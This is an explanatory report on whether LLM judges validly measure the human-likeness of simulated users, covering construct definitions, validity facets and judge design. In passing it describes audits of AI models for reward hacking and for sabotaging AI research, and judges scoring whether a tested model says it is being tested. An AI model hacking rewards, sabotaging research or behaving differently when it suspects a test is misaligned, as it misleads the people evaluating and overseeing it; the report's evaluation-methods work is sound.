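# Are LLM Judges a Valid Measure of Human-Likeness in Simulated Behavior?

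## What LLM judges of human-likeness do, and what a valid measurement is

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score, label or compare outputs, usually those of another language model. Developers first used LLM judges to grade chatbots' answers. Many now also use them to grade simulators, which are language models that play a person, such as a user, a patient or a survey respondent. The judge scores how human the simulator's output looks.

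Suppose a shop that is about to replace its customer-service chatbot uses a simulator to play a customer. The simulator is told that the parcel is nine days late and that the customer wants a refund and is losing patience. It writes the first message, then exchanges messages with the chatbot until the matter is settled or the customer gives up. An LLM judge, instructed to rate from 1 to 5 how much the customer's messages sound like a real person's, reads the transcript and returns a 4. Whether that 4 is a valid measurement depends on what score the judge would have given real customers' messages and on what the shop means to do with the number.

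Researchers already use scores of this sort. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026), GPT-5 Mini rates "user-likeness" from 1 to 5 based on brevity, informality and the pacing of information. The paper also reports human ratings for four settings of the simulator. The judge's ratings and the human ratings rise together, but the judge's are lower in every setting, with 1.63 against 2.23 in the lowest-rated setting and 3.39 against 3.77 in the highest. So even when the judge and people agree on the direction, the same score from each may not indicate the same degree of user-likeness.

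### Why developers simulate people, and who acts on the scores

The first reason to use an LLM judge is that it is cheap and fast. *GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) describes a common way to choose between versions of a customer-service agent. Simulated customers talk to each candidate, a judge scores the transcripts, and the team promotes the higher-scoring candidate. This costs a few cents per transcript. Running a controlled study with people for every candidate would be far too slow, since the model, the prompt and the tools keep changing. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), for example, needed 451 human participants to run 165 tasks.

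Some tests also can't be run with real people, whatever the budget. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of how mental-health chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. It would be wrong to try an untested chatbot on people in crisis, so clinicians wrote ten personas, ranging from acute suicidal thoughts to no sign of risk, and the simulator played each one in five conversations.

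Product teams, AI developers and government evaluators are among those who act on the results. Anthropic has used Petri, its open-source auditing tool, in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Petri, one model simulates a scenario and another scores what happens. The UK's AI Security Institute made Petri a major part of its tests of whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

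All of this depends on how realistic the simulator is. The *Sim2Real* study compared 31 simulators with its human participants and found the simulators too cooperative and too uniform in style, with little realistic frustration or ambiguity. This made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates above the human baseline. Someone therefore has to check the simulator, but doing so by hand brings back much of the expense that simulation was meant to avoid. LLM judges of human-likeness are used to automate this check.

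### Three parties and two kinds of judging

Each of these tests has three parties: the simulator, the system under test, and the judge. Their names vary a good deal between projects. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026), which keeps the roles unusually clear, tests agents that use software tools on behalf of a simulated user. *MIRRORBENCH* (Hathidara, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for simulators alone.

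| Work | Simulator | System under test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belli and colleagues | user-agent | chatbot under evaluation | judge-agent |
| Anthropic (Petri) | auditor | target | judge |
| Gholami and colleagues | user simulator | agent | separate judges for agent and simulator |
| Hathidara and colleagues | user proxy | assistant | judge |

One model can fill several of these roles. In an early VERA-MH experiment, Claude Opus was the user, the chatbot and the judge. A role can also involve simulating more than a person. Petri's auditor writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up the results they return, so the whole setting has to look real.

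A judge can score either the chatbot or the simulated user, and the two tasks are easy to confuse because both produce a score for the same transcript. VERA-MH's judge-agent scores whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, and took suitable action. Whether the simulated patient was believable is a separate question, which Belli and colleagues put to clinicians. In *ToolTurns*, one group of judge prompts grades the agent and decides whether it met each request, while a different judge scores the simulated user on seven dimensions. *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses one judge to score whether the simulated user reads like a real person typing and another to record, turn by turn, what the companion chatbot did and what the user disclosed.

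Realism scores and conduct scores can change independently. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave Petri's auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. In audits for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), the realism win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. This is the share of pairs in which a simulated transcript is picked over a real one as the more realistic. The conduct score, the rate at which the target hacked, did not change significantly, so it did not reflect the gain in realism.

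This report asks whether the judge that scores the simulator's human-likeness is valid. The chatbot can affect that score, since a clumsy answer can provoke an odd reply from the simulator. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) told its human annotators to look only at the customer's messages and to ignore how well the chatbot did. Hathidara and colleagues tested for this effect by changing the chatbot while keeping the judge the same. Scores shifted a little, and the ranking of simulators mostly held.

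A score's name may also not show how much of it measures human-likeness. *ToolTurns* gives realism a weight of 0.15 and natural language 0.10 in its overall "simulator quality" score. The other 0.75 goes to qualities such as relevance, clarity and progress towards the goal. These are good qualities in a test user, but real people often lack them.

### From judging answers to judging people

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the method in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had six models answer 80 two-part questions, then asked GPT-4 and 58 experts, mostly graduate students, which of two answers was better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. They concluded that a strong model could stand in for human raters of chatbot answers.

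Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) write in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* that most early work on LLM judges defended their use by showing that their scores correlate with human ratings. They doubt that this is enough, partly because researchers have collected human ratings so inconsistently that it is often unclear what the ratings measure.

Within months, researchers were using LLM judges to rate social behavior as well as answers. *SOTOPIA* (2023) put AI agents into social situations, such as a negotiation, and asked GPT-4 the same questions about their behavior that human annotators had answered. One of the seven dimensions rated was believability, on a scale from 0 to 10, according to *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025). As late as 2026, Hathidara and colleagues wrote that most LLM judges evaluate assistants, and said they were repurposing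 the technique to evaluate the user's side.

Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4 could tell which answer people prefer, but that evidence does not carry over to human-likeness. People tend to prefer answers that are complete, clear and polite, and an annoyed customer's messages typed on a phone are frequently none of these. The annotators' instructions in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* list vagueness and inconsistency among the signs of a human, and polish among the signs of a bot. A judge that reliably picks the preferred answer could quite possibly rate the less human-like messages as more human-like, and the 85% figure is not evidence either way.

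### Reliability and validity

Human-likeness is a construct, a property that a measurement is meant to capture but that nobody can observe directly. Reliability is how consistent the results are when the same thing is measured repeatedly. Validity is how well the evidence supports interpreting the score as a measure of the construct for a stated use. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, random error harms reliability and systematic error harms validity.

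An invented example shows how much they can differ. A panel of people rates four transcripts for how human the customer seems, and an LLM judge scores each transcript three times.

| Transcript | Average human rating | Judge, run 1 | Judge, run 2 | Judge, run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customer, terse | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Real customer, rambling | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulated customer, polite | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
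| Simulated customer, very polished | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The judge gives the same scores every time, so its repeatability is perfect. Its average score of 3.25 is also close to the panel's 3.0. But its individual scores differ from the human ratings by an average of 2.25 points on a scale with a four-point range, and it scores both simulated customers higher than both real ones.

Measured cases are less tidy but go the same way. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had two small open models score 300 answers three times each, from 0 to 100. One gave identical scores all three times on 97.3% of the answers, the other on 92.3%. Their correlations with the average of nine human raters were 0.275 and 0.340. These are weak judges by current standards, and the construct was answer quality. For human-likeness there is *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still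 Sound Natural* (2026), whose judge always picks the most probable next word and so should return the same score each time. The researchers labelled real conversations 5 and those from an ordinary assistant model playing the user 1, and marked a third group by hand. With the best of ten prompts the judge was still off by 1.2 points on average. (Answering 3 every time would miss each of the two fixed labels by 2.)

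Reliability figures can also mislead when they don't measure the judge itself. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that rerunning one prompt measures only the noise in how the model samples its words. To learn about the judge, an evaluator needs correct answers to compare with, or several wordings of the prompt. Some evaluators use a coefficient from educational testing that needs neither, but in Zhu's results it mostly reflected the test material. Claude Haiku 4.5 marked short science answers against checklists and got 4.72% of the items wrong, yet the coefficient was 0.5223 for its verdicts and 0.5231 for error-free ones. In simulations with the same error rate, a different choice of answers to mark moved the coefficient anywhere from 0.01 to 0.68.

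What, then, would a valid judge have to do? Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, propose two conditions. Write J(x) for the judge's verdict on an item x, and J(Tx) for its verdict after an edit T:

- S = Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)], over edits that leave the construct as it was
- R = Pr[J(x) ≠ J(Tx)], over edits that change it

S and R should both be high. For the shop's judge, changing the order number should not affect the score, and rewriting the customer's grumbling as courteous paragraphs should lower it. A judge that answers 4 to everything has S = 1 and R = 0. Chen and colleagues tested how well seven judges could tell whether scientific claims go beyond their evidence. When they required S to be at least 0.90, S was 0.945 and R was only 0.319, so the judges missed about two thirds of the edits that mattered.

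An LLM judge can rate simulated users as more realistic than users written by people. Gholami and colleagues ran their simulator judge on 622 dialogues that people had written for an older benchmark. It gave the human-written users 0.58 for realism, or 0.61 without the one-line items, and gave simulated users about 0.76. They attribute much of the gap to differences between the two sets of dialogues. The simulated conversations were longer, had more follow-up questions and involved a different assistant, and the human text often reads like benchmark material. That is a fair defense of the simulator but hardly one of the judge, because it means that length and elaboration affected the realism score.

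### Valid for what?

Under the U.S. professional standards for educational and psychological testing, a judge can't be called valid in general. Shepard (2016) explains that the standards define validity by how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use, and that they treat interpretation and use as one idea. A test that is adequate for one purpose therefore needs new evidence before it is used for another.

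*GAUGE* shows that a judge can agree with human raters and still not measure task success, though it tested scores of the agent and not of the simulator. An LLM judge closely reproduced the satisfaction ratings of a three-person panel, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But 57.5% of the conversations that the panel rated satisfactory had failed at the customer's task, against 57.3% of all conversations in the sample, so satisfaction carried no information about success. Bodhwani and colleagues call such a test "human-validated yet mis-anchored". A judge with different instructions and access to the task and the agent's tool calls ranked 25 agent configurations almost as a check of actual outcomes did. Its scores were good enough to catch a broken agent but were a poor basis for choosing between two strong ones, because it favored the worse of two nearly equal agents 31% of the time.

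The shop's score of 4 out of 5 might likewise be good evidence that people would find the simulated customer natural, but weak evidence of whether the new chatbot will satisfy as many real customers as simulated ones, because "human-like" covers several different properties. Some teams already treat these properties separately. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) uses people's preference for a simulator's naturalness only as a diagnostic. Before release, the simulator must also preserve the user's intent, stay comprehensible, and keep downstream results stable from run to run.

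The suicide-risk test shows why that caution is sensible. Clinicians gave VERA-MH's early simulated users an average of 4.1 out of 5 for realism. In a later validation, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians also rated how openly the simulated users disclosed their risk. These ratings matched the prompted level exactly in only a minority of conversations, although most mismatches were by one category. So clinicians can find simulated users realistic even when the test doesn't include the intended proportion of people who hide what they are thinking.

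## Deciding what "human-like" is to mean

Clinicians rated realism and disclosure separately for VERA-MH, and the two are different properties of the same conversation. Researchers therefore have to decide which property a judge of human-likeness should measure before they can check whether it is valid. Three properties are commonly called "human-like", and the judge's correct answer depends on which one is meant.

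### Three constructs and their correct answers

Perceived human-likeness is how human a transcript seems to human raters. Source distinguishability is how well a judge can tell human transcripts from machine ones, as checked by an evaluator who knows the true source. Behavioral fidelity is how closely simulated behavior matches what real people do in the same situation. It can concern one person or a whole population, so it takes up two of the four rows in the table below.

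| Construct | Correct answer for the shop's simulated customer | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived human-likeness | The rating that a chosen group of people would give | A panel from that group |
| Source distinguishability | "Human" or "machine", whichever is true | A record of where the transcript came from |
| Behavioral fidelity, one person | What a particular customer did | That customer's own conversations |
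| Behavioral fidelity, population | The mix of behavior among customers with late parcels | Data on a representative sample of them |

Perceived human-likeness is whatever the raters judge it to be, so it matters who they are. *UXSim* (2026) had ten graduate students with experience in search research compare activity logs from two simulators of search engine users. They rated one simulator 4.1 out of 5 for human-likeness and the other 1.9. Many said the preferred simulator seemed human because it could change its mind after a bad search. Each pair of logs had one from each simulator and none from a real searcher, so the ratings show which simulator seemed more human to these students, but not whether people search like either of them.

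Source distinguishability is the easiest of these to score, because every transcript has a true source. It goes back to Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge questions a respondent and decides whether it is human. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) objects that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't show which human qualities are missing. A judge can also get the right answer for reasons unrelated to the customers' behavior. If the shop's real chat logs all use a date format that the simulated ones don't, a judge could tell them apart without reading what the customers wrote.

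A judge can assess fidelity to one person only if it sees that person's behavior. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), researchers produced two simulations of each of 100 real conversations and marked which one was more faithful to the original user. The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, ranked the two the same way in 88% of pairs, excluding pairs that it scored equally. Agreement was 80.5% where its two scores were one point apart and 97.4% where they were at least three points apart. The shop's judge couldn't do this task because it reads only the simulated transcript.

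Fidelity to a population is a property of a set of transcripts, so no single transcript can have or lack it. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) defines it as how closely a model reproduces the distribution of responses in the population it is supposed to represent. *ConvApparel* (2026), a benchmark for simulated shoppers, reports a human-likeness score separately from its population comparisons, which include the number of turns and how often shoppers reject a recommendation. It also requires a match only in the respects that affect the task, which is sensible because no simulator will match people in everything.

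### One convincing customer, a thousand times

An extreme case shows how far these constructs can come apart. Suppose the shop's simulator has produced one excellent transcript, in which a patient customer explains the problem clearly and gets a refund. Anyone would take the customer for a real person. The simulator then returns this transcript, word for word, 1,000 times. The shop's real customers are more varied (all the figures are invented):

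| Kind of customer | Share of real customers | Share of simulated customers | Real cases the new chatbot would resolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and clear | 60% | 100% | 95% |
| Angry | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Vague, gives up early | 15% | 0% | 20% |

A judge that reads one transcript at a time gives each a 5. These scores are correct if the construct is perceived human-likeness, because human raters reading one transcript at a time would give the same scores. But the simulator has no population fidelity, because it has reproduced only one customer. In the test, the chatbot succeeds every time, while with real customers it would succeed in 0.60 × 95% + 0.25 × 50% + 0.15 × 20% = 72.5% of cases.

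Source distinguishability also depends on what the judge sees. The judge might do no better than guess from one of these transcripts but could recognize the machine immediately from any two.

The problem comes from averaging and not from any weakness in the judge. Write q(x) for how often the simulator produces transcript x, and J(x) for the judge's score. The average score is then

- average = Σ q(x) J(x)

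Each transcript is scored independently, so a simulator can achieve the highest possible average by repeating the one transcript that the judge scores highest. Tuning a simulator to raise this average does not reward variety and may well reduce it. A better judge or a larger sample would not change that. To measure population fidelity, an evaluator has to compare the whole distribution q with the distribution of real customers' behavior.

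Conversely, a simulator might write stilted messages that no rater would take for a customer's, yet be patient, angry and vague as often as real customers are, and give up when they would. Its human-likeness scores would be poor, but its estimate of the chatbot's success rate could still be close to 72.5% if the chatbot responds to stilted messages much as it does to ordinary ones.

### From a vague idea to a score

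Social scientists have long had to measure things that people define differently, such as democracy. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the same kind of problem, and they adapt a framework that the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier published in 2001. It has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything that people might mean by a term.
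2. The systematized concept is one explicit definition, tied to things that someone can observe.
3. The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces the scores. For an LLM judge this includes the model, the prompt, the scale and the rule for combining results.
4. The measurements are the scores themselves.

Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. They first choose which groups to consider and adopt a definition. From research on language, they then take a list of observable patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease, and define the measurement as the number of these patterns in a text. They wait until then to decide who will do the counting and to write the instructions. The last step is to check whether the scores are valid, after which the evaluator may need to return to any earlier step.

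The shop could do the same. If it wants population fidelity, its systematized concept might be that simulated customers get angry, leave out the order number and give up as often as real customers with late parcels do. The instrument would then be a judge that marks whether each behavior occurs in a transcript, plus a short program that compares the totals with the shop's records. The judge would never rate how human anything is. If the shop wants perceived human-likeness instead, it needs to name the raters whose opinions count and the exact question they would answer, and the judge's task is to predict their answers.

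The shop in fact told a judge to rate how much the customer sounds like a real person, which goes straight from the background concept to the instrument. Wallach and colleagues say this is common in machine learning. For example, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping gave only a general definition of a stereotype, so crowdworkers had to rely on their own, possibly contradictory, ideas of what counts. An LLM judge with a vague prompt has to do much the same. Even a careful definition may not fix this, since Chehbouni and colleagues cite evidence that LLM judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt.

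Separating the definition from the instrument also helps show what a disagreement is about. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that U.S. courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Critics called it unfair because it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides defined fairness differently, and more data could not have settled which definition to adopt. Likewise, if one judge calls a simulator human-like and another doesn't, both may be accurately measuring different constructs.

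### Seven kinds of evidence

Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven facets, each requiring its own evidence. They stress that validity is a matter of degree. The table applies the facets to a judge of simulated customers.

| Facet | What it asks | Evidence that would support a human-likeness judge |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the scores look plausible? | Staff who read customer chats every day find nothing absurd among the highest- and lowest-scoring transcripts |
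| Content validity | Does the instrument cover all of the construct and nothing else? | The judge's instructions include every behavior in the definition and leave out other qualities, such as progress towards the goal |
| Convergent validity | Do the scores agree with other, validated measures of the construct? | Scores rise and fall with those of a trained panel that answered the same question |
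| Discriminant validity | Do the scores stay apart from measures of other things? | Among transcripts that the panel finds equally human, longer or politer ones don't score higher |
| Predictive validity | Do the scores predict related facts that the instrument doesn't use? | Simulators with higher scores give chatbot success rates closer to those with real customers |
| Hypothesis validity | Do the scores bear out what researchers already know about the construct? | If earlier studies found that people take terse complaints for human more often than polished ones, the scores show the same pattern |
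| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the scores? | After teams start choosing simulators by score, the simulated customers stay varied, and those who write poor English don't vanish from the tests |

How much each row matters depends on the construct. Failing the predictive test is serious for a judge presented as a measure of behavioral fidelity. A judge presented only as a measure of how human a transcript seems may fail the same test and still measure that well, in which case the failure shows that the shop picked the wrong construct for its purpose. Agreement with a panel that reads single transcripts is not evidence of population fidelity, because the panel doesn't measure that either.

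Content validity also requires that the rule for combining results fit the definition, which is easy to overlook. The overall simulator-quality score in *ToolTurns* would fail this requirement as a measure of human-likeness because it gives realism a low weight.

The usual check on an LLM judge is how well its scores correlate with human ratings, which is convergent evidence. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement gives false security when the other measure is unvalidated. Two crime-risk tools that both use arrests as a proxy for crime will tend to agree, and both will omit crimes that lead to no arrest. Two LLM judges that both give tidy prose higher scores could likewise agree because of that shared bias.

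Even a comparison with people can go wrong if the people and the judge answered different questions. Chehbouni and colleagues give the example of SummEval, a benchmark of human ratings for text summaries. Its annotators rated fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later studies used these ratings to validate LLM judges but had the judges score summaries one at a time or in pairs, sometimes on scales of 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. One study used its own definition of fluency and another gave none. These differences would make any correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings hard to interpret, whether high or low.

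### Believability as the only evidence

Researchers who simulate whole societies have relied heavily on face validity. In *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) reviewed 35 papers in which several LLM agents interact and stand in for people. They counted validation as subjective if it rested on somebody's judgment or on a loose resemblance to familiar social patterns. Subjective validation was the only primary technique in 22 papers, and 15 of those used no other kind of validation at all. At worst, researchers asked a language model to rate its own believability.

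Larooij and Törnberg argue that untrained people are notoriously bad at recognizing AI text. If LLM judges only do this job as well as people, which is one argument for using them, they see that as a reason to distrust the human ratings. They add that a poor simulator can pass if raters see only its text and never a real example beside it. Statistical comparisons tend to find differences that raters miss, such as simulated messages being longer, politer and more articulate than people's.

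These counts describe a young field as of March 2025, when the search for papers ended. The review also left out simulated survey respondents and agents that act alone, so its proportions may not hold for simulated customers or patients. But the problem persists. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026), a later review, found that papers often present evidence that individual agents work and treat it as if it supported claims about the simulated society.

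Larooij and Törnberg argue, more fundamentally, that researchers often validate the wrong thing. Many social media simulations test how changing a platform's algorithm would affect its users. Their builders check whether the posts read like real posts, although the result depends far more on when and how users respond to one another. For the shop, it matters a great deal whether customers give up after a second useless answer, and this may matter much more than whether they write "pls".

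Believable text may even make such errors harder to notice. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker et al., 2026) uses the term "Fluency Fallacy" for evaluators' failure to tell sound agent decisions from unsound ones when a fluent explanation comes with them. For example, a simulated customer might accept a small voucher after two messages, remarking that life is too short to argue about a parcel. A rater can easily believe in this person, and the remark makes the rater less likely to ask whether most customers would take the voucher. In *UXSim*, the logs of the preferred simulator included its written "thoughts" and "reflections", so some of its advantage may have come from this narration rather than from how it searched.

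Taillandier and colleagues base the idea on earlier work in psychology and don't estimate how large the effect is. Researchers can also warn raters about polish, as *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* did in its instructions. This should help against polished wording, but it probably helps less against a decision that merely sounds reasonable. A judge tuned to agree with the raters will copy whatever mistakes they still make.

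### When believability is enough

For some purposes, people's impressions are the outcome that matters. *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual* (2026), a study of AI exercise companions, puts believability ahead of realism. On this view, an agent is believable if its behavior is coherent and lifelike in context, and users can go along with it even when they know it is artificial. Making the agent more human-like than believability requires can put people off. A developer of such companions therefore has good reason to measure perceived human-likeness, but little reason to test whether many companions together would behave like a human population.

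Taillandier and colleagues take a similar view of serious games, which are made for purposes such as training. They consider these games one of the best uses of LLM agents, because a plausible story and an engaged player matter more there than a match with data. Interface prototypes seem to be another case. A designer who fills a mock-up of a forum with invented posts, to see where the layout breaks, needs posts that look right. But however believable the invented members are, the designer can't use them to learn what share of real members would report an abusive post.

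Zhao and colleagues argue that a simulation that reproduces a familiar pattern can be good enough to illustrate or explore an idea, but not to predict the effect of an intervention. The simulation may produce the pattern through a different process from the one people use, in which case there is no reason to trust it once conditions change. Replacing one chatbot with another is such a change. Even for exploration, Taillandier and colleagues require that the pattern survive a new random seed, a reworded prompt and a different model, and that real data could contradict it.

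### Keeping a record of the choices

A reader who sees only the final score can't tell which construct a team chose or what it tested. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) provides a form for recording both, with 45 questions on five cards organized around Adcock and Collier's framework. The right-hand column shows what the shop might write if it chose perceived human-likeness.

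| Card | What it records | Possible entry for the shop's judge |
|---|---|---|
| Context (questions 1–9) | The setting, its risks, the material and the audience | Chats in English about late parcels; the product team will use the scores to choose a simulator |
| Evaluation criteria (10–18) | The definition, its origin and what it misses | How likely adult online shoppers think it is that a person wrote the messages; misses variety between customers |
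| Prototyping (19–27) | The test data, the prompts and models tried, and the reason for stopping | 200 chats, 40 of them chosen because raters disagreed; results for all six prompts |
| Pipeline (28–37) | The final model, prompt and scoring rule | Exact model version and full prompt; average of three runs |
| Evaluation (38–45) | Checks on the scores, their limits and possible harms | Agreement with the panel for each kind of customer; not for estimating the chatbot's success rate |

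Some of the questions would catch mistakes that a correlation can't. Question 12 is whether anyone should be evaluating the concept at all. Question 26 is whether the team changed its criteria after tuning the judge. A team that tries six prompts may unintentionally shift its definition to fit the prompt that performed best. For the tests themselves, Chehbouni and colleagues suggest starting with what the judge must never do, which is often easier to state than what it should do. The shop might decide that its judge must never mark a real customer as machine-like just for being rude.

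The cards begin at the systematized concept and skip the background concept, so a team can fill them in without listing the other meanings of "human-like" it could have chosen. They were also designed around text summarization, safety alignment and data labeling, and Chehbouni and colleagues caution that they may not transfer fully to other uses. They don't set a pass mark, because how good a judge has to be depends on the decision it will be used for.

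## Designing the judge's task and its controls

Once a team has chosen a construct, it has to decide what the judge reads and what form its answer takes. The shop's judge reads one transcript and returns a number from 1 to 5. Other designs can give different results for the same simulator.

### What the judge reads

A judge that reads a single transcript must rely on what it learned in training about how customers write. Sometimes that is the only option, for example when a new product has no customers yet. If real conversations exist, the prompt can include one. The judge can be told which conversation is real and asked to rate how similar the simulated customer is to the real one, or it can be shown both without labels and asked which customer is the real person.

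Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, gave simulated messages two scores, using chatbot conversations and Reddit threads. For the first, the judge read a person's earlier messages, the current conversation and two candidate replies, one of them the person's own. It then rated which reply the person had written, on a scale from 1 (the real reply) to 7 (the simulated one). For the second, the judge rated how much of the real reply's content the simulated reply covered. On Reddit, GPT-5 scored notably well on content but was little better than a much smaller model at passing for the person. Its long replies probably covered more of what the person had said, but their length also made them sound like an assistant's. Training a simulator to raise its content score did not significantly improve its score for passing as the person.

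Another reason to doubt similarity as a measure of human-likeness is that the same person could have said many other things. A customer with a late parcel might write "where is it" or "just refund me". If the real customer wrote the first and the simulator writes the second, the simulator loses points for similarity even though its message is just as human-like.

If the construct is fidelity to one person, the prompt also has to include that person's history.

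The score also depends on which real transcripts the judge compares the simulated ones with. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had Petri re-create 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages, then had a model pick the more realistic of two transcripts. They tried two methods of making the re-creations more realistic. When compared with the real session for the same task, re-creations from the better method were picked less than 20% of the time with both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8. When compared with all 50 real sessions, regardless of task, they were picked 33.1% of the time with Sonnet 4.6 and 29.0% with Opus 4.8. Comparing transcripts of the same task is the stricter test because the judge can't react to a difference in task instead of realism.

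### What the judge returns

The judge can answer yes or no, give a number on a scale, or choose between two transcripts. A scale keeps more detail than a yes or no, but people and models may follow different conventions about what each number means. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, had three LLM judges rate essays, dialogues and answers that people had already rated on ordered scales. On six of the seven sets of material, all three judges gave lower average ratings than people did. Rao and Callison-Burch note that unstated rating conventions could produce this pattern. Such conventions could also explain why GPT-5 Mini rated user-likeness lower than people did in every setting.

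Scales also produce inconsistent ratings and many ties. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), models rated chatbot answers ten times each, and one rating in five, often more, differed from the most common rating for that answer. On a scale from 1 to 5, Llama 70B gave a higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred in only 50.1% of pairs, and many of the other pairs were ties. A finer scale may help. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, found that judges using decimals agreed with people better than judges using whole numbers, whose scores bunched together. More detailed instructions seem to help less. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), they made scores more consistent when the prompt changed but barely improved the judge's ability to tell good material from bad.

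If the judge chooses between two transcripts, nobody has to define what each score means, but the result is only relative. The choices may not form a ranking either, since Ahlqvist and colleagues found cases where A beat B and B beat C, yet C beat A. Long conversations are also hard to compare whole. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) splits audio conversations into short windows, has the judge compare these, and picks the conversation that wins the most comparisons. For the shop, this method could miss anything that builds up over a conversation, such as a customer losing patience.

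Asking a weak judge to choose the real conversation, instead of giving a score, does not make it a strong judge. The judge in *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* was off by 1.2 points on its scale, and it picked the real conversation only 71% of the time when asked to choose. That figure came from the best of ten prompts, so it probably overstates the judge's accuracy a little.

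### One quality at a time

Psychologists have long known of the halo effect, in which a rater's impression of one quality affects the ratings of others. A judge that scores several qualities in one answer may have the same problem. If the shop's judge scores a customer high for informality because of a spelling mistake, it may also raise the scores for emotion and impatience.

Petri's standard judge scores about forty qualities in one call. Ahlqvist and colleagues compared it with a judge that scores one quality per call. Both judges used the same description to score, from 1 to 10, the extent to which the AI system under test said it was being tested. One researcher rated 65 audit transcripts by hand for comparison.

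| Judge model | Qualities per call | Rank correlation with human ratings | Average error, in points | Average bias, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | One | 0.815 | 1.60 | −0.15 |
| Opus 5 | About forty | 0.763 | 1.97 | −1.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | One | 0.247 | 2.80 | −1.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | About forty | 0.162 | 3.08 | −2.80 |

Scoring one quality at a time brought both models closer to the human ratings and removed most of Opus 5's tendency to score too low. But the choice of model mattered far more, and GPT-5.4 did badly either way.

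The test was small and included only transcripts that at least one judge had flagged. The human ratings were not independent, because the researcher could see the judges' scores and explanations while rating, though not which model had written them. The gain also may not carry over fully to human-likeness, which is more of an overall impression than something a judge can find in the text, like a remark about being tested.

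Forty qualities is also an extreme number, so splitting up a prompt that covers three or four may help less. Rao and Callison-Burch had their judges score qualities both together and separately on nine sets of material. The figures changed, but their main conclusions about whether cheaper classifiers can replace LLM judges did not. *RPC-Bench* favors separate scoring because one odd score is then less likely to affect the others.

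Some scores need to be judged together with others in one call. Ahlqvist and colleagues still used a single call covering forty qualities to get Petri's overall score of how concerning a transcript is, because that score sums up the rest. A team whose definition of human-likeness has several parts can score each part in its own call and combine the scores by a stated rule.

### Order, ties and repeated calls

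LLM judges sometimes favor a transcript because it comes first or second, so evaluators usually randomize the order. This keeps the bias from favoring either the simulated or the human transcripts overall, but doesn't remove it. Suppose a judge always answers "A", regardless of content. With random order, it will pick the simulated transcript in about half of the pairs, so the simulator will seem impossible to tell from a person. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the problem, because this judge will pick a different transcript when the order is reversed. Ahlqvist and colleagues used both orders for their 50 coding sessions.

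An evaluator also needs a rule for ties. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, GPT-5 Mini scored 998 real messages and, separately, a language model's reconstruction of each one. The real message scored higher in 63.2% of pairs, the two tied in 24.9%, and the reconstruction scored higher in 11.8%. The judge's accuracy is 63% if ties count as errors, 76% if each tie counts as half correct, and 84% if the evaluator drops ties.

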